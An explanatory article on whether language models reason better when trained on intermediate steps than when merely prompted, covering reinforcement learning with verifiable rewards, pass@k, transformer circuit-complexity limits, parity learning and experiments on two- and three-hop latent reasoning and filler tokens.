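# Prompting versus trained intermediate steps in language-model reasoning

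## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question directly or write out intermediate steps first, which often helps. A user can ask for these steps, or a developer can train the model to write them unasked. Researchers disagree about how much the training adds. Some argue that a model that is only asked for steps still depends on shallow heuristics, which are rules that reach an answer from surface features or stored associations and skip the steps the task requires. They think only training on the steps can change that. Others argue that the model already has the ability and needs only a prompt to use it.

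An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The critics quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accept that such results are real, but they question how the trained models reach them.

### How a model produces an answer

A model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, is next-token prediction. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This minimises −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far). A forward pass is one run of the network, from the tokens so far to the probabilities for the next token. It goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the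 question is.

A base model has had no training beyond pretraining. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from few-shot prompts, which add examples. Neither kind changes the model's weights. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can use results it has already written. In immediate answering, the model writes no intermediate steps, so any reasoning has to happen inside the network.

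A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then updates the weights to make rewarded solutions more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known case. The developers started from a base model and rewarded correct answers and a prescribed layout, but put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Their algorithm, GRPO, scores each solution against others for the same question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

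An outcome reward depends on the final answer, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Both train the intermediate steps. An outcome reward does so by raising the probability of every step in a chain whose final answer is rewarded, including useless steps.

### One question, two routes

The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes the example question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The question has two hops, first from Nikola Tesla to his age at death, 86, and then from 86 to radon, the element with that atomic number. The question doesn't state the number 86, so a model that follows these two hops has to produce it, either in its written output or internally.

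A shortcut gets from Tesla to an element without using the age, 86. Plenty of text connects Tesla with coils and coils with copper, so a model could answer "copper" from those associations alone. A shortcut can also produce the right answer: if a trivia page in the training data put Tesla next to radon, the model may have stored the pair and can answer "radon" without retrieving an age. The post's term for this is a spurious success. Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model that recalls the age as 87 and answers "francium" has still taken both hops.

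An experimenter can tell the routes apart by choosing questions on which shortcuts fail. The post's dataset has so many possible answers per template that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. It also avoids questions like the birthday of the 17th US president, because that phrase is so closely associated with Andrew Johnson in text that the two hops are practically one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter design, in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts so that the models could not recall the combined fact from memory. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Success in this setting is hard to attribute to shortcuts, but failure may reflect how the model learned the facts.

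Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside the network instead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found internal features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". (In the Tesla example, the equivalent would be to replace 86 with 79 inside the network and get gold.) They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so asking which of the two a model "really" uses can be a mistake. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the study shows that such reasoning happens but not how often.

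### Three claims under one name

The statement that models rely on heuristics until someone trains their steps runs together three claims:

- (a) Missing ability: models cannot reason in several steps until training has worked on their steps.
- (b) Unused ability: they can, but by default they do not.
- (c) Removal: training the steps gets rid of the heuristics.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, come close to the missing-ability claim, though only for hard problems. They argue that a model can learn to solve algebra exercises from textbook solutions because these roughly follow the steps a person would take to find them, whereas published proofs of hard problems leave out how they were found. For example, the solution to the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad takes a few sentences and needs no special knowledge,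 yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it, after a lot of geometric exploration. The solution is widely available online, but there is little to no discussion of why the commonly tried approaches fail, so a model that learns from this text is trained on finished proofs and hardly any examples of the search for them.

We would have evidence that a base model lacks an ability if it failed on a class of problems under every prompt and at any realistic number of attempts, but succeeded after its intermediate steps were trained. Soundly reasoned solutions from the base model would be evidence against this. Failure is weaker evidence than success because it covers only the prompts that someone thought to try.

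A large gain from a small intervention is evidence of unused ability if the intervention leaves the weights unchanged and gives no hint about the solution. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of each reply from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, as a full stop with two line breaks followed by the word "Okay", and let the model continue. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The model's counterpart trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. They chose the opening by how well the model's sampled answers agreed with one another, without consulting any correct answers, so the choice revealed nothing about the solutions.

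A trained model that solves problems beyond the reach of all such interventions would be evidence against unused ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found no sign of this in the RLVR models they tested and concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. An ability can't be both missing and unused for the same model on the same problem, but it could be missing for olympiad proofs and unused for school algebra.

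A higher score after training does not establish that the training removed a shortcut, because an outcome reward is the same for "radon" however the model reached that answer. A better test changes the surface feature the shortcut relies on and keeps the logic fixed. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes models that did arithmetic as if the order of operations never mattered. They could solve problems with a fixed template, but their accuracy collapsed when experimenters shuffled the premises. If a model's accuracy still collapses on this test after training on its steps, the shortcut has survived despite the higher score. If its accuracy holds, training has removed at least that shortcut.

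Experimenters can also edit the written chain. If changing 86 to 79 leaves the answer at radon, the answer did not depend on the written number. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. That is weaker evidence against removal than it sounds, since a step that checks for errors and finds none also leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers in the article also acknowledge that negative findings, particularly from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

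### Where a prompt, a search and a reward act

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over chains. With x for the question, z for a chain of thought and y for the answer,

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The probability of an answer y is a sum over possible chains, each contributing its own probability times the probability of y given that chain. Usually the chain ends by stating the answer, so the second factor is 1 or 0 and the sum is the total probability of the chains that end in y. When the model answers immediately, the only chain is the empty one. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), a chain is useful when the answer is harder to model directly than the chain and the answer given the chain. For example, Tesla's age at death (86)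 and the name of element 86 (radon) are both common knowledge, but the pair "Tesla, radon" is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a model's chains recall 86 and end in radon, 20% get the age wrong, and 50% follow the association from Tesla to copper. The model would then answer correctly 30% of the time.

Adding "think step by step" to the prompt changes x to x′, and p(z | x′) might put 80% on the chains that go through 86. Without the instruction, that probability returns to 30%. This is elicitation, which brings out an ability without changing the weights. Fixing the opening tokens of a reply is similar, since it restricts the sum to chains that begin with those tokens.

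Search at decoding time leaves p(z | x) unchanged and samples from it repeatedly. The gain depends on how the search selects an answer. Majority voting estimates the most probable answer under the sum, as Phan and colleagues point out. Here that answer is copper, which is wrong, and more votes would make it more likely to win. A verifier (a program or model that judges correctness) does far better if it can look up Tesla's age, because there is a 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, chance that at least one of ten samples is right.

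Rewarding the model changes its weights, which changes p(z | x) for the plain question. After RLVR, 80% of the chains might go through 86 with no instruction at all. The trained model and the prompted model would then score the same on this question, so we couldn't tell from equal scores whether training taught the model something new or made it routinely do what it already could. Like search, RLVR is limited to the chains the model happens to sample, because it can reinforce only those. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* makes this point about R1, whose training had to start from a model that could already guess reasonably well.

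A model can rely on heuristics when generating either the chain z or the final answer. The chain may follow loose associations, such as Tesla to coils to copper, or it may be sound while the answer depends on the input x alone. Training that improves p(z | x) does not fix the second problem.

### Rare or absent?

Missing ability means that p(z | x) is practically zero for every good chain, and unused ability means that it is merely small. One attempt per problem cannot separate the two. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

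pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 1%, and an experimenter who tries a few times will probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. But pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent samples is correct, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

The formula applies to each problem separately, but benchmark scores are averages across problems. A model with an average pass@1 of 1% might solve each of a hundred problems 1% of the time, which gives a pass@256 of 92%. It might instead always solve one problem and never solve the other ninety-nine, which gives a pass@256 of 1%. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. If a base model solves each of a hundred problems 1% of the time, and training raises that rate to 50% on eighty of them but lowers it to zero on the other twenty, pass@1 rises from 1% to 40% while pass@256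 falls from 92% to 80%. Yue and colleagues reported curves that cross in this way.

When k is large, a model can succeed by luck. A program that names one of the 118 elements at random answers the Tesla question correctly 0.85% of the time, and it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. From final answers alone, it is hard to distinguish from a model with a real 1% ability. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains on problems that the models seldom solved. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model answered 25 problems correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one chain was correct. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming tasks, because a wrong program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests by accident.

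### The trouble with "untrained"

A training signal is whatever pushes a model's weights towards a behaviour, including patterns in its training text. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, so a base model has had many intermediate steps to imitate, even though it has not been rewarded for producing its own. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) presents evidence that models reason by applying procedures from documents that contain similar reasoning.

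Developers of recent base models often include reasoning examples in the training data deliberately. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family that Wang and colleagues used, describes a late training stage of about 100 billion tokens. Roughly 8.3 billion of them are synthetic "thinking" data, including reasoning traces from other developers' models such as QwQ and Gemini, and about 6 billion more are instruction data. The developers included both to prepare the model for later training. Olmo-3-7B still counts as a base model because it has only been trained to predict text. Its jump from 42% to 78% is good evidence that it had unused ability, but does not show that the ability arose without a training signal. Wang and colleagues trace the effect of their opening to the training text.

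Other developers disclose less. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but the company denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Science News reports that the developers admit the base model's data could have unintentionally included output from OpenAI's or others' models. Both statements can be true, which leaves R1's starting point uncertain.

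Cleaner evidence requires control over everything the model has trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses synthetic tasks, in which the researchers set the operations, the written steps and the mix of examples at each stage. With the same amount of compute, an intermediate stage of training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. However, models trained this way differ from the ones people use. The claim that heuristics persist without any training signal is close to untestable in the models people use, because all of them have had one. Experiments can still compare a model that has been rewarded for its steps with one that has not.

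## Why do hard problems need intermediate steps?

Theorists can study an untrained network on a task they define themselves. They ask whether any weights would let the network do the task without written steps, and whether training would find those weights. Suitable weights probably don't exist for composing a long list of permutations. They do exist for computing the parity of a hidden set of bits, but gradient descent, which trains a network through many small changes to its weights that each reduce its error, has almost nothing to guide it to them.

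### What one forward pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a small network then processes it. A layer does this for all positions in parallel, but when each operation depends on the result of the one before it, the number of layers limits how many operations fit into one forward pass.

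Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. To find the final arrangement, a person would track the current one, out of 120 possibilities, and update it after each shuffle. Mathematically, this means composing a list of permutations. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough.

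Theorists describe the limit with classes of logic circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), transformers without written steps stay within TC⁰ if they have a fixed number of layers and store numbers with about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Composing a list of permutations of five elements is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that no such transformer can therefore do it in one pass for lists of every length, unless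 TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

Written steps get around the limit. If the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, the next forward pass only has to combine the latest arrangement with the next shuffle, which takes a lookup in a fixed table. Each written token re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so T tokens allow T operations in sequence. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. (The proof allows different weights for each input length.)

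They also trained small transformers on the permutation task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, the networks learned the task. To test whether the steps helped only by providing more labels to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to output the running composition at each position of the input, without reading those outputs back. These networks failed even though they had the step labels.

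The same limit applies to some school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve these problems immediately only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. If it writes out the usual steps, five layers of constant width are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The networks they trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on worked solutions learned to produce whole solutions.

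The number of steps a model needs depends on the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length, say ten for a thousand tokens, adds little to what a transformer can solve. With a linear number, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. The cups are such a machine, with 120 states. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The constructions assume logarithmic precision, an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that there is no length beyond which extra steps stop helping. For any reasonable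 chain length r(n) of at least n, a chain of length r(n)^(1+ε) solves strictly more problems, however small ε is. Their proof doesn't assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

Prompting a model to write intermediate steps would supply the missing serial computation just as well as training it to do so, as long as the model can already produce the right steps.

### What training can find

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer can compute it. Attention adds up the ones, and the small network determines whether the total is odd or even. This again takes enough precision to hold the total. Parity becomes hard to learn when the learner doesn't know which bits to include.

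For example, suppose only bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 of an eight-bit string determine the answer. In the string 10110101, those bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. The learner sees many strings with their answers and has to work out which of the 70 possible sets of four bits determines them.

Gradient descent relies on slightly better guesses getting slightly better scores, which doesn't happen here. Knowing three of the four relevant bits leaves the answer at even odds, because the last one can always flip it. Each of the 69 wrong sets of bits gives a rule that agrees with the correct one on exactly half of all strings, even if the only mistake is using bit 7 instead of bit 8.

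In longer strings the signal all but disappears. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on a known bound for this. Let N be the number of candidate rules and F a bound on the typical size of the model's own gradient. Then, averaged over all inputs, the gradient of the error varies from one correct rule to another by

variance ≤ F² / N

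For 32 relevant bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is typically less than a billionth of F. Even a tiny calculation error can be larger than that.

Now suppose the training data also include the running parity after each relevant bit. For the string 10110101 the steps are:

| Step | Inputs | Running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bit 2 = 0 | 0 |
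| 2 | previous parity 0, bit 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | previous parity 1, bit 5 = 0 | 1 |
| 4 | previous parity 1, bit 8 = 1 | 0 |

The first step copies a bit. Every later step writes 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so the learner only has to find the right two inputs. In the 64-bit problem, even the last step has only 4,465 possible pairs (drawn from 64 bits and 31 earlier parities), compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of bits without intermediate steps.

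Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it has labels for the intermediate results. These labels combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains. The proof relies on teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. They then trained networks on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. The network with labels only for the final answer learned nothing, while the one with step labels and teacher forcing solved the problem. A network that had step labels but used its own earlier results got better at the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance because errors built up from step to step. A filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked fixed this.

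Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had proved a similar gap for recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. They showed that such a network can efficiently learn any problem in P, not just parity, if it is given labels for enough intermediate results. Without those labels, some of these problems cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm, under standard assumptions from cryptography. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, on 32-bit strings. It learned the task easily with the labels, but had learned nothing after more than two million training steps without them.

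The negative results for parity itself are narrower. They concern gradient descent, and Kim and Suzuki note that their theorem assumes adversarial noise, the worst possible kind. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden set from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Wies and colleagues add that a variant of gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time can also learn parities if the starting weights are specially constructed.

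In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of difficulty that applies to any task, not just artificial ones like parity. Their "globality degree" is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together to get usable information about the answer, beyond what token frequencies provide. For the parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64, the degree is 32, and using running parities as intermediate steps lowers it to 2. They conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance only on tasks whose globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

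Researchers first tested whether transformers could judge if a path connected two points in a random network of 24 points and 24 links. Accuracy quickly passed 80%, but the models seemed to rely on how many links each point had. For their main test, the researchers therefore arranged the links in either one large ring or two rings of n points each. Every point then has the same number of links, and no set of fewer than n links reveals the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task within 100,000 iterations once n reached 7. Training on steps that trace the path from one point to the next made the task easy.

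Abbe and colleagues also considered a model that can write any text before answering but has no labels for that text. They conjecture that writing it doesn't help, and prove this for a variant of the ring task under idealised training. This is the closest theoretical result to the missing-ability claim. The set-up resembles training with an outcome reward, except that the network starts from random weights instead of a base model's, so it hardly ever writes a useful chain that a reward could reinforce.

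### Shortcuts that are exact until the inputs change

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a way of simulating a finite-state machine in far fewer layers than the machine has steps. Such a shortcut can be exact, unlike the association from Tesla to copper. Adding up the ones, for example, is an exact shortcut for parity. They proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist for a surprisingly large class of machines, but that one exists for the five cups only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

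Shallow transformers with standard training did learn shortcuts for many machines, but these shortcuts did badly when the inputs followed a different distribution or were longer than in training. For example, if nearly all the training strings for parity contain between 10 and 30 ones, a network can learn which of those totals are odd without learning anything about a total of 38. The task was to output the machine's state at every position, so labels for the steps did not by themselves prevent the problem. Training the networks to write the states one after another, with attention weighted towards recent tokens, led them to the step-by-step solution.

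Models trained on written steps can still fail on longer problems. When Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on written paths of 6 steps, it scored perfectly on similar examples but failed on paths of 12. It handled the longer paths when each new step could use only the question and the latest state. With the same restriction, a model trained on parities of up to 30 bits still worked on parities of about 50 bits.

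In a more recent experiment, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small transformer to keep its steps internal by imitating the internal state of a teacher that writes them out. Each step of the task multiplied the running result by a new number and added 1, modulo 50. With two or three steps, the researchers could read the intermediate results from the network's activations. With four or more, they usually found only the last one or two. The task partly allows the network to skip earlier results, because some multiplications erase most of the information about them. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for instance, leaves only five possible results. When the modulus was prime, so that multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation largely vanished.

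### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility results apply when inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. For inputs of a particular length, a network may still be able to solve the problem. It could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing a thousand shuffles to one in ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine this way if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore be able to handle quite a long list, if training ever led it to this method.

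The results are also about the worst case. A network that can't solve every instance of a problem may still solve most of them, including all the ones people tend to ask. Conversely, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean any trained model has them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model is probably too expensive to run. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect such theorems with the behaviour of trained models.

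The theorems don't establish whether ordinary questions need intermediate steps. The question about Tesla's age and the chemical elements takes two hops, and none of the theorems shows that a network with dozens of layers can't make both in a single pass.

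## What do models do when they must answer at once?

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models often answered each half correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. The researchers called this the compositionality gap. If a model answers both halves of 100 questions correctly but gets only 60 of the combined questions right, the gap is 40%.

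The gap has narrowed since then but hasn't closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on a wider range of two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year, or from a word to the Spanish translation of its opposite. Averaged over four tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. It shrank mostly among the smaller models, and not at all between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. Models that could reason before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

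A small gap doesn't prove that a model combined the two facts, because a shortcut that happens to give the right answer also narrows the gap.

### Taking the shortcuts away

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test to exclude answers that models could reach through shortcuts. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by combining two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But it could also answer correctly because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in text, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

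The researchers started with pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' training data, most of which is secret. They then gave each model the same questions with the name replaced by "the person". If a model still answered correctly, it could have been guessing, so they didn't count that question. They also didn't count replies in which the model wrote the linking fact, such as "1984", before its answer. The score is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly, among those where it knows both individual facts.

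Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest of the 41 models, at only 8.4% and 7.6%. With written steps, GPT-4o scored 92.8%. But the results depended heavily on the middle step. The two models scored 82.6% and 84.5% when it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of a university's country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Years are the middle step in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so they largely determine the average, while the country scores come from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together.

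Scores were about three times as high on similar questions without these precautions. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had written, the starting point and the answer appeared together in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This makes a shortcut possible, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 used one.

Researchers could search the training data of OLMo 7B, an open base model. They found 110 questions for which the model knew both single facts at some point in its pretraining and was probably not guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The starting point and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. These cases are few, but they show that next-token prediction alone can produce some two-hop reasoning, without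 any reward for the steps.

### Teaching a model new facts

Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts more firmly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts were in separate documents, and each came in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question combining the two facts, along with its answer, to teach the task. The test used the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without steps, their accuracy was no better than chance.

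One possible reason is that a forward pass runs through the layers in a fixed order. The network has to identify Hay as Russ's wife before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so it can't combine the two facts if it retrieves the birthplace in an earlier layer. The researchers therefore trained facts about spouses into Llama's lower layers and facts about birthplaces into its upper layers. This didn't help, and neither did an additional training signal that pushed the network to represent Hay internally while it processed the question.

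Accuracy rose above chance when both facts were in the same training document. But a model that sees Russ and Showing in one document can learn to link them directly, so this may be another shortcut. Accuracy was also above chance when the facts were in the prompt, where the model doesn't have to recall them.

The clearest success combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have made both hops. But if it knew both facts for about 65% of the questions, it combined them in less than a third of those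 cases. The researchers don't know why one real fact makes such a difference.

### Two hops, three hops and four

Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the question about Tesla and the elements, has tested newer models on questions with up to four hops. The first hop has a whole number as its answer, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next hop leads from that number to the element with that atomic number, the US state that was that number in order of joining the union, or the winner of an award such as a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number. Further hops go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the winner to a date of birth.

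One three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the Union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

Greenblatt checked that missing knowledge wouldn't explain the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. The table shows how two models did without reasoning. "Filler" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question before the model had to answer.

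| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Every model scored at or near chance on four. Progress has not been entirely steady, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

Hidden reasoning may have inflated Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Users can't turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply himself, showed it 20 solved examples and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. But he accessed the model through OpenRouter, an intermediary service that may sometimes have failed to pass on reasoning that took place. He put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The 20-token limit on the model's output left little room for hidden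 reasoning, and its failure on four-hop questions suggests that it wasn't writing out steps. The unusual set-up might also have lowered its scores.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls more at four hops than a constant success rate per hop would predict. If every hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, the model would get 60% of two-hop questions right, 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop questions. Greenblatt's results were close to the first two figures but lower than the third. When the prompt repeated the question and included a lookup table for each hop, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The fixed number of layers may help explain the drop, but the difficulty seems to lie less in following a chain of four links than in recalling each fact from memory early enough for the next hop to use it.

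Work on older models also suggests that timing contributes to failures. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which many two-hop failures occurred because the network completed the first hop too late. When the experimenters copied the result from a later layer back into an earlier one and reran the rest of the network, the network could often finish the second hop. In other cases, Llama 2 models recalled the middle step but failed to use it.

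In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. As a test for 2026, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number (92) and Leonhard Euler's age at death (76). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both got this right in all 128 attempts. His harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, element 82). Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

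### Why meaningless tokens help

Counting to 300 can improve a model's answer about chemistry. This is surprising because the numbers are unrelated to the question, and earlier models didn't benefit from such text. When researchers replaced the chain of thought with dots in 2023, accuracy didn't improve.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition math problems when it answered immediately, and 51% with filler. Repeating the problem five times in the prompt also gave 51%, as did adding 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. The first model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Repetition is usually more reliable than filler. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 68%, while filler lowered it to 32%.

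Each filler token lets the network run all its layers at one more position, and the position that produces the answer can use the results. But filler doesn't send a result back to the bottom layer as a written step does, because its text is the same whatever the network has computed. The model can therefore do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers between question and answer stays the same.

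In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at these extra positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had gone through reinforcement learning for chains of thought. The tasks included adding two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and solving a short series of equations with made-up variable names, which requires no factual knowledge. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on the equations, but only from 21% to 24% on the sums.

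The researchers read the intermediate values with the logit lens, a method that treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last one and lists the tokens those activations make most likely. In the addition task, the first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the final layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

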